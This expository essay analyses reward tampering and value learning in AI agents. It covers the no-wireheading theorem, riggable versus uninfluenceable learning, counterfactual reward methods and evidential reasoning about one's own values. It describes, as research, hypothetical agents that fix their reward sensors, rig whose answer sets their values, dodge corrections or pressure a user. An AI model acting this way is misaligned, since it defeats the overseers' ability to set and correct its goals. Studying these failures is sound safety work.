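They explain the idea with a fridge. I should learn whether there is milk by seeing inside, not by deciding to look. Tampering would be like holding a picture of milk in front of my eyes as I open the door. If I think there is a 70% chance of milk, I should expect a 70% chance of seeing milk when I look without the picture. With the picture, I am certain to see milk, and the mismatch between 100% and 70% shows that something is wrong.

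The proof that such acts cannot shift the agent's values on average takes three lines. Write C(r | s, u) for the probability of reward r in state s if u is correct, which is 1 if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. The expected later probability of u in state s is then:

Σᵣ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r)
= Σᵣ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)
= C(u) × Σᵣ C(r | s, u) = C(u)

B(r | s) cancels with C(r | s) because the act preserves consistency, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. This is stricter than conservation of expected ethics because the average must equal C(u) in every state the act might bring about, not just across all of them.

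Putting this result into the formula for V gives the no-wireheading theorem. For every consistency-preserving act:

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) × Σᵤ C(u) × u(s)

The agent's objective no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent has no reason to interfere with it. In the chess example, losing on purpose with the sensors fixed at 1 is no longer allowed. Losing with working sensors is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent avoids losing.

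The condition doesn't exclude every kind of tampering. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are equally likely, and the agent reverses its sensors so that 1 reads as −1 and −1 reads as 1. In a lost game, both readings still have a probability of 1/2, so the reversal preserves consistency. But the agent will always draw the wrong conclusion from what it sees, much like an agent that rewires people to give the opposite answer and then believes them. Everitt and Hutter say that reversal also preserves consistency when the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. By their own definition, it doesn't in a lost game, because a reversed sensor reads 1 with a probability of 2/3, whereas C(1 | s) is 1/3. The theorem still holds where reversal preserves consistency, since it shows only that the agent gains nothing by tampering.

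A great advantage of the design is that designers only need to be able to query the probabilities B(r | s) and C(r | s) and compare them. They don't have to list the acts that count as tampering, or inspect the agent's internal representation of the world, which may be unreadable, to find out whether the agent believes its sensors are sound.

Everitt and Hutter tested this in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The sensors could work normally, reverse the sign of the reward, always read −3 or always read 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The test compared two agents, and both could move directly to any state. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensors read 3. The other agent could choose only consistency-preserving actions, and under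 most configurations of the simulation, all of these led to states with working sensors.

The constrained agent had to work out C(u) before it could apply the condition. This would be easy in the chess example. If B predicts a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 in a lost game with working sensors, then C(u₂) must be 1/3. The neutral position would not help, because both candidates give it the same utility. In the simulation, two well-chosen states with working sensors were enough to recover the probabilities of all ten candidates. However, the designers had to supply those states, and the simulation does not show how hard they would be to find for a more complicated agent.

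### What the no-wireheading theorem assumes

The theorem covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. The agent values acts by its present mixture of candidates, like the drone that never looked up the customer's address. This does no harm here because the agent has no later decision in which to use what it learns.

A longer-lived agent that judged every act by the present mixture would again have a motive to avoid learning. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead rates acts by the probabilities it will have after seeing the reward. These equal C(u) on average only because the agent's acts are restricted. Everitt and Hutter leave extending this to a sequence of acts as an open problem.

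They also assume that B and C agree in every state where the sensors work. Some assumption about when rewards are reliable is necessary. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that if there is no limit on how rewards may be corrupted, no agent can be sure of doing well. Its example is a robot that receives a high reward for standing in the shower. That reward may be an error, but it may also be correct, and the reward the robot would get for baking cakes instead may be the error.

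At least one available act must preserve consistency, which is a demanding requirement because the condition has to hold in every state that has a nonzero probability. If an act had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming the sensors at 1 in a state where C was unsure of the reward, the agent couldn't choose it. Everitt and Hutter ask whether it would be enough for the condition to hold on average, and whether the theorem still holds if B and C match only approximately.

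The agent must also not break its sensors by accident. Everitt and Hutter consider this reasonable, since tampering usually takes effort and an agent with nothing to gain won't bother. They need the assumption to show that the agent will learn the true utility function, because C treats observed rewards as genuine.

The theorem assumes that the inner reward always equals the true utility of the state, meaning the judge makes no mistakes. This limits the kinds of failure the theorem covers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes interfering with how rewards are computed or observed from exploiting a reward function that poorly captures the intended goal. An agent that satisfies the consistency condition could still exploit such a function.

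A candidate utility function might also assign value to the tampered reading itself, for example by rating each state according to its sensor reading. An agent that gave this candidate enough weight would fix its sensors at 1, even though it would learn nothing from doing so. The agent could never rule this candidate out, because it fits every reward the agent could observe. Everitt and Hutter therefore require that no candidate depend on the state of the sensors.

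Finally, they assume that the utility function is independent of the state, C(u | s) = C(u). The state includes everything the act has brought about, so the agent can learn about its values from the reward but not from what it has done. The proof depends on this. If C(u) varied with the state, the same three lines would give an average of C(u | s), and the value of an act would be:

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) × Σᵤ C(u | s) × u(s)

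An agent could then gain by choosing a state in which an easily satisfied candidate utility function is more probable. The theorem therefore does not establish what happens when an act is evidence about the agent's values.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that make an observation after each action. Such an agent learns which reward function is correct while already trying to maximise it. A reward function here assigns a number to each complete history, so it is a utility function over histories.

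A learning process assigns each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h) at the end of each complete history h. A policy π specifies how the agent chooses its acts after any partial history. The agent scores each complete history by the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities given that history, as in Dewey's rule. It follows the policy with the highest expected score.

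The learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. That is, after any partial history that the agent might have reached, the following sum is the same for every π:

Σₕ P(h | past, π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

The sum averages reward functions, not scores. Unless some candidate reward functions are combinations of others, the sum stays the same across policies only if no policy can change the expected probability of any candidate. Armstrong's earlier post *reward function learning the learning process* gives a shorter definition, "both Bayesian and independent of policy".

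Uninfluenceable learning is about facts. Let μ be an environment, which specifies how likely each observation is after any given history and act. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a probability for each. The learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule P(R | μ) that says how likely each reward function is in each environment, and the agent's probabilities after every complete history are the ones it would get by learning about the environment and applying that rule:

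P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, average both sides over the histories that could follow from a policy. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of P(μ | h) is P(μ | past), the agent's current probability for that environment. The expected probability of R is therefore:

Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | past)

The expression no longer contains the policy. This step assumes that the choice of a policy is not evidence about the environment. The assumption plays the same role here as C(u | s) = C(u) in the no-wireheading theorem.

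### Asking a parent

The converse is false, as Armstrong and colleagues show with the example of a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. Whether the learning process is good depends on what the child believes about its parents:

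| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it from either of them. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. It asks its mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1.

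When all four combinations are equally likely, the child can't make "banker" more probable, and its expected score is 5.5 whichever parent it asks. Even so, no fact about the parents determines which career is right. If one did, it would determine the right career in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother becomes certain that banking is correct. Since the child could be in this environment, banking must be correct there. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from its father becomes certain that medicine is correct, so medicine must also be correct there, which is a contradiction.

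An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable learning process. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent receives the reward function for that side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it will play white but want black to win, or the reverse. The probability that it will want white to win is 1/2 whether or not it swaps them. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. If it would win half its games and could always lose on purpose, the swap would raise its expected score from 0.5 to 1.

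Unriggability is also fragile if the process is influenceable. In *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a follow-up post by Armstrong, the agent finds a parent's diary before asking either parent. If the diary raises the chance that the mother will say "banker" to 0.8, while the father's stays at 0.5, asking the mother is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and asking the father is still worth 5.5. The definition has to hold after every partial history, so a process in which the agent might find this diary was never unriggable.

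Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same probabilities for every observation and the same expected reward function after every history. The new process may need a different set of environments, but the best policy is the same under both processes.

The follow-up post illustrates this with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career. Whichever parent the child asks, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its opinion. The chances of hearing "banker" or "doctor" are the same as with four equally likely combinations, but the answer is now the ghost's opinion, which the child cannot affect. Finding the ghost's diary would change the child's expectations about both parents equally, and the process would remain unriggable.

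The construction in the paper is less intuitive. It keeps the four combinations, but in the environment where both parents would say "banker", the correct reward function is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. If both would say "doctor", the coefficients are swapped, and if they would disagree, the correct function is an equal mixture of the two. In the environments where the mother would say "banker", these functions give values of 14.5 and 5.5, which average to 10, the value the child expects after hearing her answer. The theorem therefore guarantees the same behavior, but it may rely on "facts" that no designer had in mind.

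### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can make an agent choose an act that is worse by the standard of every reward function it might learn. Suppose again that the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", but that asking the mother now costs 1 under both reward functions. The scores are:

Asking the mother: 9 by the banker function, 0 by the doctor function
Asking the father: 10 by the banker function, 1 by the doctor function

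Both functions give a higher score to asking the father. But a child who asks its father is scored by the doctor function and gets 1, while a child who asks its mother is scored by the banker function and gets 9. The child therefore asks its mother, and would do so as long as the penalty for asking her was below 9.

Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, under every candidate reward function, every possible outcome of the first policy scores lower than every possible outcome of the second. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable learning process never does this.

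The parent example shows why. The number 9.5 lies between the scores for asking each parent under the banker function, and 0.5 lies between them under the doctor function. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, both functions have an expected probability of 0.5 whichever parent the child asks, so the average of the two numbers is always 5. Under both functions, asking the father scores above the number and asking the mother scores below it, so asking the father must be worth more than 5 and asking the mother less. The actual values are 5.5 and 4.5, and the child asks its father. With a riggable process, the average depends on whom the child asks. It is 9.5 for the mother and 0.5 for the father, so the argument fails.

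A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a loss. If asking the mother carried no extra penalty, the child would lose no reward according to either the banker or the doctor function. The paper proves that a process is riggable if and only if one could replace its reward functions with others, without changing how evidence selects among them, so that the best policy would sacrifice reward with certainty. The learning process creates the risk of a loss, but whether the loss occurs depends on the reward functions the agent is learning about.

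### Learning what would have happened

The same paper gives a method for turning any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour. The agent can write a reward function itself and put it in the envelope. But if it must instead maximise the reward function the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, it gains nothing by doing this, because its own note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

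To apply the method, designers choose a default policy π. In each environment, the correct reward function is the one that the original learning process would have produced if the agent had followed π there:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

The result depends on the environment and on a policy the designers have fixed, so the agent's actual acts can't affect it. If the child's default policy is to ask its mother, the correct career is whatever she would have said. A child who knows she would say "banker" can go into banking without asking her.

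Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move costs 0.1, the money is worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. An agent that asks neither parent remains evenly divided between the two reward functions.

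The researchers trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each act by trial and error, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each setting. One agent used the original learning process, and the other used the counterfactual version with "go to the mother" as its default policy. The best policies have these values:

| What the agent believes | Original process, by its own measure | Original process, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual process |
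|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, answer unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the original agent walks to its mother to hear an answer it already knows, because it can't count banking as correct until she says so. If both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them and takes the money, just as the sophisticated agent in Cake or Death avoids asking the programmer. Taking the money is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under the agent's own even mixture, although both parents would have told it to take the stethoscope.

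When all four combinations are equally likely, the original agent asks its father because he is closer. Its score of 2.45 looks poor only because the researchers took the mother's answer as correct. If the default policy had been to ask the father, his answer would have been correct, and the original agent would have scored 5.2 as well. Under the counterfactual method, the designers choose between the parents so that the agent can't.

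### What the repair requires

The guarantees in the 2020 paper assume that the agent knows how its learning process works and all the relevant probabilities, including its prior over environments. They also assume finite sets of acts and observations and a fixed number of interactions with the environment. Designers must define the process precisely before the agent starts. If the process is "ask a parent", they have to say what counts as asking and as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while it is running "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers lose much of their freedom to correct mistakes later.

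*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the counterfactual method with diagrams of which variables can causally affect which. It calls a process uninfluenceable if the agent cannot change the process's expected output, which is closer to what the 2020 paper calls unriggable. In its example, a user wants an agent on a grid to collect diamonds, but the agent's reward program starts out rewarding rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent visits him, and the agent can also change the settings itself. An ordinary reinforcement learner makes the program reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that uses the counterfactual method, with a default policy of visiting the user and staying there, can predict that he would have set the program to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

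Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent can have no motive for influencing the actual reward function except to make it more informative about what the function would have been under the default policy. Their result assumes that the reward function doesn't itself affect the world or reveal how the world will develop, and that it scores only the state of the world. The remaining motive can still be dangerous, since an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to find out what he wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites counterfactual evaluation as a condition that removes the incentive to tamper, but its summary omits this qualification.

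The agent must also be able to work out what would have happened under the default policy. It can learn this from experience if people would change its reward function in the same way in the actual and the hypothetical case. Everitt and colleagues compare this with an agent that treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and learns about it directly from what people do. Because the agent never observes the intended reward function, designers must tell it how likely each piece of evidence is under each candidate reward function. A common model assumes that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but it doesn't describe evidence the agent has tampered with. The counterfactual method avoids this difficulty, but the agent may ignore a genuine correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy.

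Both methods need a fact about what people want that exists independently of what the agent does. In an earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, Armstrong required the result of learning to depend only on the state of the world at the start. A commenter doubted that such a fact always exists. In the commenter's view, people may already want to have a nice time or to stay in control of their machines, but their preferences about the distant future probably don't yet exist in enough detail to act on, and will emerge only if they reflect. Another commenter replied that these values must already be implicit in how a person's brain works, because otherwise the person would have no reason to care what the reflection concluded. Armstrong answered that some values would come out the same under many hypothetical conditions, while others would depend heavily on the details. For the latter,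 the designers' choice of a default policy would largely determine what the agent learned.

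## The argument that a choice can bear on values it does not cause

The guarantees against manipulated learning concern what an agent's acts cause. An evidential agent also counts what its acts indicate, so it may have a reason to steer its values that those guarantees do not cover. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The agent weights each candidate utility function by its probability given the act.
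2. The act is evidence about which candidate is, or will be, the agent's own, beyond everything the agent already knows.
3. On a common scale, the agent can satisfy some candidates to a greater degree than others.

If all three are true, an act that is typical of agents with easily satisfied values has a higher expected utility than its effects alone would give it. The agent will therefore accept somewhat worse effects in order to act as those agents do, although its values stay the same.

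### A detour and a sealed file

Suppose the drone's engineer recorded the correct utility function in a sealed file last year, and that it is either u₁ or u₂, each with a prior probability of 0.5. The drone first chooses a route. Someone then opens the file, and the drone maximizes the function inside. It can reach a utility of 3 under u₁, but only 1 under u₂.

Route A is a detour that costs 1 under either function, and route B is direct. Engineers who chose u₁ also tended to tune the steering towards detours. As a result, 80% of the drones that took the detour turned out to have u₁, compared with 20% of those that flew direct. If the drone applies these figures to itself, the evidential calculation runs:

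Detour (A): 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 − 1 = 1.6
Direct (B): 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

The causal calculation uses the prior probabilities for both routes, because neither route changes what is in the file:

Detour (A): 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1
Direct (B): 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

So an evidential drone takes the detour and a causal drone flies direct. The causal drone does so whatever its prior, because if u₁ has probability p, the detour is worth 2p and the direct route is worth 2p + 1.

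Flying direct is also better under each candidate, giving 3 instead of 2 under u₁ and 1 instead of 0 under u₂. A friend who had read the file and wanted the drone to do well would recommend the direct route whatever it contained, just as the friend in Newcomb's problem recommends taking both boxes. A causal theorist concludes that the premise about weights is wrong, and that the agent should weight each candidate by its probability independent of the act.

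The most that the evidential drone would pay for the detour is the difference the route makes to the probability of u₁, multiplied by the difference between what the drone can reach under the two functions:

(0.8 − 0.2) × (3 − 1) = 1.2

The product is zero if the route is no evidence about the file, or if the drone can do equally well under both functions.

### Why the conservation theorem allows this

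The detour does not violate conservation of expected evidence, even though the drone expects to be more confident of u₁ after taking it. After the detour, opening the file has a 0.8 chance of raising the drone's probability for u₁ to 1 and a 0.2 chance of lowering it to 0. The average is 0.8, which equals P(u₁ | A), so the expected change from opening the file is zero.

The theorem also holds for the choice of route. The prior of 0.5 is consistent with the other two probabilities only if the drone initially thinks it is equally likely to take either route. Its expected probability for u₁ after learning its own choice is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, as the theorem requires. But this is an average over both routes, and the drone can pick the route whose choice would be good news.

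Armstrong and colleagues point out that in an unriggable learning process, the expected reward function is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present value. Once the drone has chosen a route, its probability for u₁ is a martingale, but choosing the detour moves that probability from 0.5 to 0.8.

To rule out the detour, one needs a further assumption. For every candidate utility function u and every act a:

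P(u | a) = P(u)

With this assumption, the evidential weights equal the causal ones, and both kinds of drone fly direct. But the assumption doesn't follow from the rules of probability, because it is consistent to believe that the route and the contents of the file are correlated.

### Where the guarantees make the assumption

According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey's reassurance that an agent cannot deliberately make a candidate utility function more probable applies when the distribution over candidates is well behaved. In Dewey's rule, a history includes the agent's own acts, so two histories with the same observations but different acts can support different candidates. The evidential drone's distribution obeys the laws of probability, yet the drone can raise the probability of u₁ by choosing how to act. "Well behaved" must therefore also mean that acts are not evidence about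 values.

The post says the reassurance is useful for safety only if the designers understand and trust the overall utility function that the agent will apply at its time horizon. It also suggests approximating the missing assumption by having the agent predict changes in its values with a model that leaves out any influence of its acts on them. Such a model "doesn't have to be right, it just has to exist". The post calls this a weird sort of doublethink, though one that somewhat resembles how people reason about moral information. To stop the drone taking the detour, the model would have to leave out the correlation between route and file as well as any causal influence.

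In his equation 1, Armstrong weights each possible world by P(w | e, a), which he describes as the probability of world w given that the agent has seen evidence e and *would* choose act a. The result for the drone depends on whether this "would" is evidential or causal. In a footnote, he declines to define counterfactuals because "an intuitive understanding is sufficient here", and refers readers to work by David Lewis and by Allan Gibbard and William Harper on causal decision theory.

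The contents of the file are part of the world. On the evidential reading, if the drone takes the detour, worlds in which the file contains u₁ have a total weight of 0.8, and equation 1 gives the evidential results of 1.6 and 1.4. This happens even if the designers supply a faultless P(C(u) | w), which is 1 when the file in world w contains u and 0 otherwise. The shift comes from the probabilities of the worlds, so a better account of what makes a utility function correct would not prevent it.

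Conservation of expected ethics (equation 2) is ambiguous in the same way. On the evidential reading, the expected probability of each candidate given each act must equal its present probability. The drone fails this test because the expected probability is 0.8 and the present probability is 0.5. On the causal reading, the act counts only through its effects, so the expected probability of u₁ is 0.5 for both routes and the drone passes. A designer could confirm that the condition holds causally and still have built an agent that chooses evidentially and takes the detour.

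The forum contributor who observed that fixed weights add up to a single utility function also noticed that Armstrong's formula closely resembles EDT. Under Equation 1, an agent that has already worked out its utility function u should maximise the sum of P(w | e, a) × u(w). The contributor's example is a harmful disease that makes people unable to punch themselves in the face. An evidential agent wants to punch itself in the face, because doing so raises the probability that it is healthy.

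Suppose the disease has a utility of −100 and a prior probability of 10%, and throwing the punch has a utility of −1. Punching then has an expected utility of −1, since only healthy agents can do it, while refraining has an expected utility of −10 at best. The argument only works if the disease prevents the *choice* to punch. If it only paralysed the arm, sick and healthy agents could both choose to punch, and the agent would learn nothing about its health until it saw whether its fist moved. The contributor was discussing health, but the same argument applies to a fact about which utility function is correct.

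Everitt and Hutter state their version of the assumption explicitly as C(u | s) = C(u). In an appendix, they also give a joint distribution over utility functions, states and rewards, conditional on an act. The prior C(u) is a separate factor in this distribution and does not depend on the act, so learning which act the agent performed does not change the probability of u.

Their fridge example makes the same assumption in ordinary language. They say I should not learn whether the fridge contains milk by deciding to look in it. This is usually right, but suppose a man tends to look when he dimly remembers buying milk. If there is milk on 70% of all days but on 90% of the days he looks, his decision to look is good evidence of milk, unless he had already taken the memory into account.

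Their consistency condition can leave the drone with no permitted act if the assumption is false. Suppose the drone's beliefs about its utility function give u₁ a probability of 0.5 whatever it does, while its predictions of reward reflect the 80% and 20% found in other drones. After the detour, in a state where the two functions give different rewards, the drone predicts the u₁ reward with probability 0.8, but its beliefs about its utility function imply a probability of 0.5. After the direct flight, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5. Both routes therefore violate the condition, even though nobody has tampered with the drone's sensors. Everitt and Hutter exclude this case by assuming that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensors work.

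The definition of uninfluenceable learning contains the assumption in how it treats evidence. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the probability of an environment from its prior probability and from how well it predicts the observations, *given* the acts. The calculation leaves out how likely the agent was to perform those acts in that environment. In their diagrams, the environment and the policy are separate starting points with no common cause. The drone's engineer is a common cause, because he wrote the file and tuned the steering.

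The sealed file otherwise seems an ideal case of uninfluenceable learning. A fact about the environment determines which utility function is correct, and nothing the drone does can change that fact. But if the agent's choice of policy π is evidence about the environment μ, the expected probability of a reward function R becomes:

Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | past, π)

This expression depends on the policy, so the proof that uninfluenceable learning is unriggable no longer works. For u₁, the expression equals 0.8 if the drone's policy is to take the detour and 0.2 if its policy is to fly direct.

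### Whether the choice reveals anything

The 80% and 20% figures come from drones whose steering influenced their route. It is much less clear that these figures apply to a drone that chooses its route by calculating expected utility.

A commenter in a forum discussion of evidential decision theory made an objection of this kind. Someone who does not know their own utility function, the commenter says, would ordinarily calculate the value of an act as an average over the candidates:

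E[U | a] = P(u₁ | a) × E[u₁ | a] + P(u₂ | a) × E[u₂ | a]

An agent that decides this way gets no information about its utility function from its own act, so no problem like Newcomb's arises.

Both functions appear in the formula, whichever of them is correct. Two drones that are identical except for the contents of their files have the same candidates and the same probabilities, so they calculate the same values and take the same route. The detour is therefore as likely under u₁ as under u₂. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule P(u₁ | A) = P(u₁).

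The original figures conflict with this. They imply that, if the drone is equally likely to take either route, it takes the detour 80% of the time when u₁ is correct and 20% of the time when u₂ is. But a drone that calculates 1.6 for the detour and 1.4 for the direct route will take the detour every time, whatever the file contains. Its choice therefore leaves the probability that u₁ is correct at 0.5, and the detour is worth only 1.

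The drone now never flies direct, so the probability of u₁ given that it flies direct is undefined. But suppose it occasionally takes the direct route at random, equally often under both utility functions. The probability of u₁ given a direct flight is then also 0.5, and flying direct has an expected utility of 2. A drone that understands how it makes decisions will therefore fly direct. The figures that favored the detour cannot be true of a drone that acts on them.

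A built-in bias doesn't necessarily restore the argument. Suppose the drone's calculation favours the direct route, but on one flight in ten the steering overrides it, towards the detour if u₁ is correct and towards the direct route if u₂ is. A drone that finds itself on the detour can then be certain that u₁ is correct, since only an override under u₁ could have put it there. However, the drone can't choose to be overridden. It can choose only the result of its own calculation, which is the same under both functions and so is no evidence about the file. The drone therefore has to consider what follows from its *deciding* on the detour, rather than from its being on the detour.

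The averaging reply assumes that the agent decides by the average. The commenter contrasted such an agent with robots that act on one particular utility function but are uncertain which one it is. Those robots' choices may well be informative, because the correct function helps produce them.

The reply also assumes that the drone knows of anything else in the calculation that depends on the correct function. Engineers who chose u₁ might, for example, also have programmed their drones to underestimate the cost of detours. Drones with different files would then calculate different values and might take different routes. But if the drone can see that it puts the cost at 1, and knows which engineers used that estimate, it can take this evidence into account before choosing, and its choice of route then gives it no further evidence. The choice is informative only if something correlated with the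 correct function affects the calculation and the drone can't see it.

### Overseers who predict what the agent will do

In the cases so far, the drone's choice could be evidence about the file only if something connected with the file had affected the choice. The choice can also be evidence about the file if something connected with the choice affected what the file contains. Suppose the drone's overseers study its program before its first flight and predict which route it will take. They put u₁ in the file if they predict the detour and u₂ if they predict the direct route. Their predictions are right 80% of the time, whichever route the drone takes.

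This gives the original figures again, with P(u₁ | A) = 0.8 and P(u₁ | B) = 0.2. The drone can still average over its candidates, and two drones with the same program will still take the same route whatever their files contain. But the overseers will usually have given u₁ to a program that leads to the detour and u₂ to one that leads to the direct route. The correct function doesn't affect the drone's calculation, but the overseers chose that function by anticipating the calculation's result. The averaging reply doesn't rule out this kind of evidence.

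The overseers need no unusual powers to predict the drone's choice. They could run its program in a simulation, or watch an earlier drone with the same program and set the new drone's values according to what the earlier one did. They could even install the values after the flight, as long as they based them on their earlier prediction. If they instead based the values on the route the drone actually took, its choice would *cause* its values, and this would be an ordinary riggable learning process. The detour would then be worth 3 − 1 = 2 and the direct route 1, so a causal drone would take the detour too.

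With a prediction, the case is Newcomb's problem with a utility function in the blue box. If the overseers' accuracy is q, the evidential values are:

Detour (A): q × 3 + (1 − q) × 1 − 1 = 2q
Direct (B): (1 − q) × 3 + q × 1 = 3 − 2q

The evidential drone takes the detour if q is greater than 0.75. In general, the break-even accuracy is one half plus the value lost by acting divided by twice the value at stake, which here is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The drone needs much more accurate predictors than the player in Newcomb's problem because the detour gives up half as much value as it might gain.

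The usual arguments for and against taking one box apply too. Drones that take the detour do better on average, but each of them would have scored 1 more by flying direct. The causal drone initially values the direct route at 2. Once it is sure that it will fly direct, it should think that the overseers probably predicted this and gave it u₂, so its probability for u₁ falls to 0.2 and it expects only 1.4. It still flies direct, because the detour would now be worth 0.4.

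As in Skyrms's variant of Newcomb's problem, an evidential drone will accept a loss to remain ignorant, in this case of its own values. If someone opened the file before the drone chose a route, the drone would fly direct whatever the file contained, so accepting an offer to open the file early is worth only 1.4, while refusing the offer and taking the detour is worth 1.6. The drone would therefore give up anything less than 0.2 to keep the file closed until it has acted.

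Armstrong's sophisticated agent in Cake or Death also avoided learning its values, but it did so because its evidence model was faulty. The drone, whose model doesn't have this fault, knows that the file has definite contents and that opening it would change only the drone's own beliefs.

The drone has this motive only if it knows or suspects that its overseers base its values on their predictions. If it believes that they chose its utility function by coin toss, its route gives it no evidence about its values, and it flies direct. The motive also depends on the overseers' policy. If they instead gave u₁ to drones that they expected to fly direct, an evidential drone would value the direct route at 2.6 and the detour at 0.4, and flying direct would be the better choice under both decision theories.

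### Comparing one utility function with another

The drone's motive depends on its being able to reach a utility of 3 under u₁ but only 1 under u₂. These numbers come from different utility functions, and it isn't obvious that one can compare them.

Pettigrew (2017) explains why in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, using the example of someone deciding whether to practise for a driving test. One utility function gives the four possible outcomes values of 8, 10, 1 and 2. Doubling these numbers and adding 1 gives 17, 21, 3 and 5. In standard expected utility theory, both sets of numbers represent the same preferences equally well, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. It therefore makes sense to say that the person prefers one outcome to another, or that one difference in utility is twice as large as another, but not that one outcome has four times as much utility as another,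 because 8 is four times 2 but 17 is not four times 5.

So multiplying u₂ by 3 should make no difference to what u₂ recommends. The drone can now reach 3 under u₂, and the detour costs 3 under u₂ instead of 1. The cost under u₁ is still 1. The evidential calculation becomes:

Detour (A): 0.8 × (3 − 1) + 0.2 × (3 − 3) = 1.6
Direct (B): 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 3

The evidential drone now takes the direct route. Its evidence and the preferences each candidate represents are the same, but u₁ is no longer the easier function to satisfy. Any multiplier above 1.25 makes the direct route the better option, so a smaller change would have been enough.

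Adding a constant can have the same effect. If every outcome is worth 1 more under u₂, the detour is worth 1.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and the direct route 1.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.2. Anything over one third is enough to change the drone's choice. The results for all three versions of u₂ are:

| Version of u₂ | Evidential: detour | Evidential: direct | Causal: detour | Causal: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
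| Multiplied by 3 | 1.6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Increased by 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The causal drone flies direct in every case because the direct route is better under each candidate. Scale can still matter to a causal value learner when the candidates favour different acts, because multiplying one candidate by 3 can then change which act the learner chooses. Adding a constant to a candidate never matters to a causal agent whose acts have no effect on which candidate is correct. Each candidate has the same weight for every act, so the constant adds the same amount to every act's expected value. For an evidential agent the weights differ between acts, so the choice of zero point matters as well as the choice of unit.

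The designers can therefore give an evidential drone a motive for the detour, or remove it, just by expressing u₂ on a different scale. If no scale is uniquely correct, there is no fact about whether u₁ is easier to satisfy than u₂, and the claim that the drone would gain by having u₁ has no definite meaning.

Causal manipulation of values also depends on a common scale, so this dependence is not a weakness specific to the acausal argument. If Armstrong and colleagues had multiplied their doctor function by 10, the child would have had no reason to prefer the parent who says "banker".

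Some designs supply such a scale. In Everitt and Hutter's model, the judge's rewards fix it. A candidate that assigns 3 to a state predicts a different reward from one that assigns 1, so multiplying a candidate by 3 produces a different hypothesis, which the agent can test. The numbers therefore mean the same thing under every candidate, and an agent built this way could expect higher rewards under some candidates than under others.

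People also compare how well different sets of values would be satisfied. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity a little more than self-direction. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but she expects the training to make her value conformity more. The job would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones. This judgment makes sense only if one can compare how well two different sets of values are satisfied.

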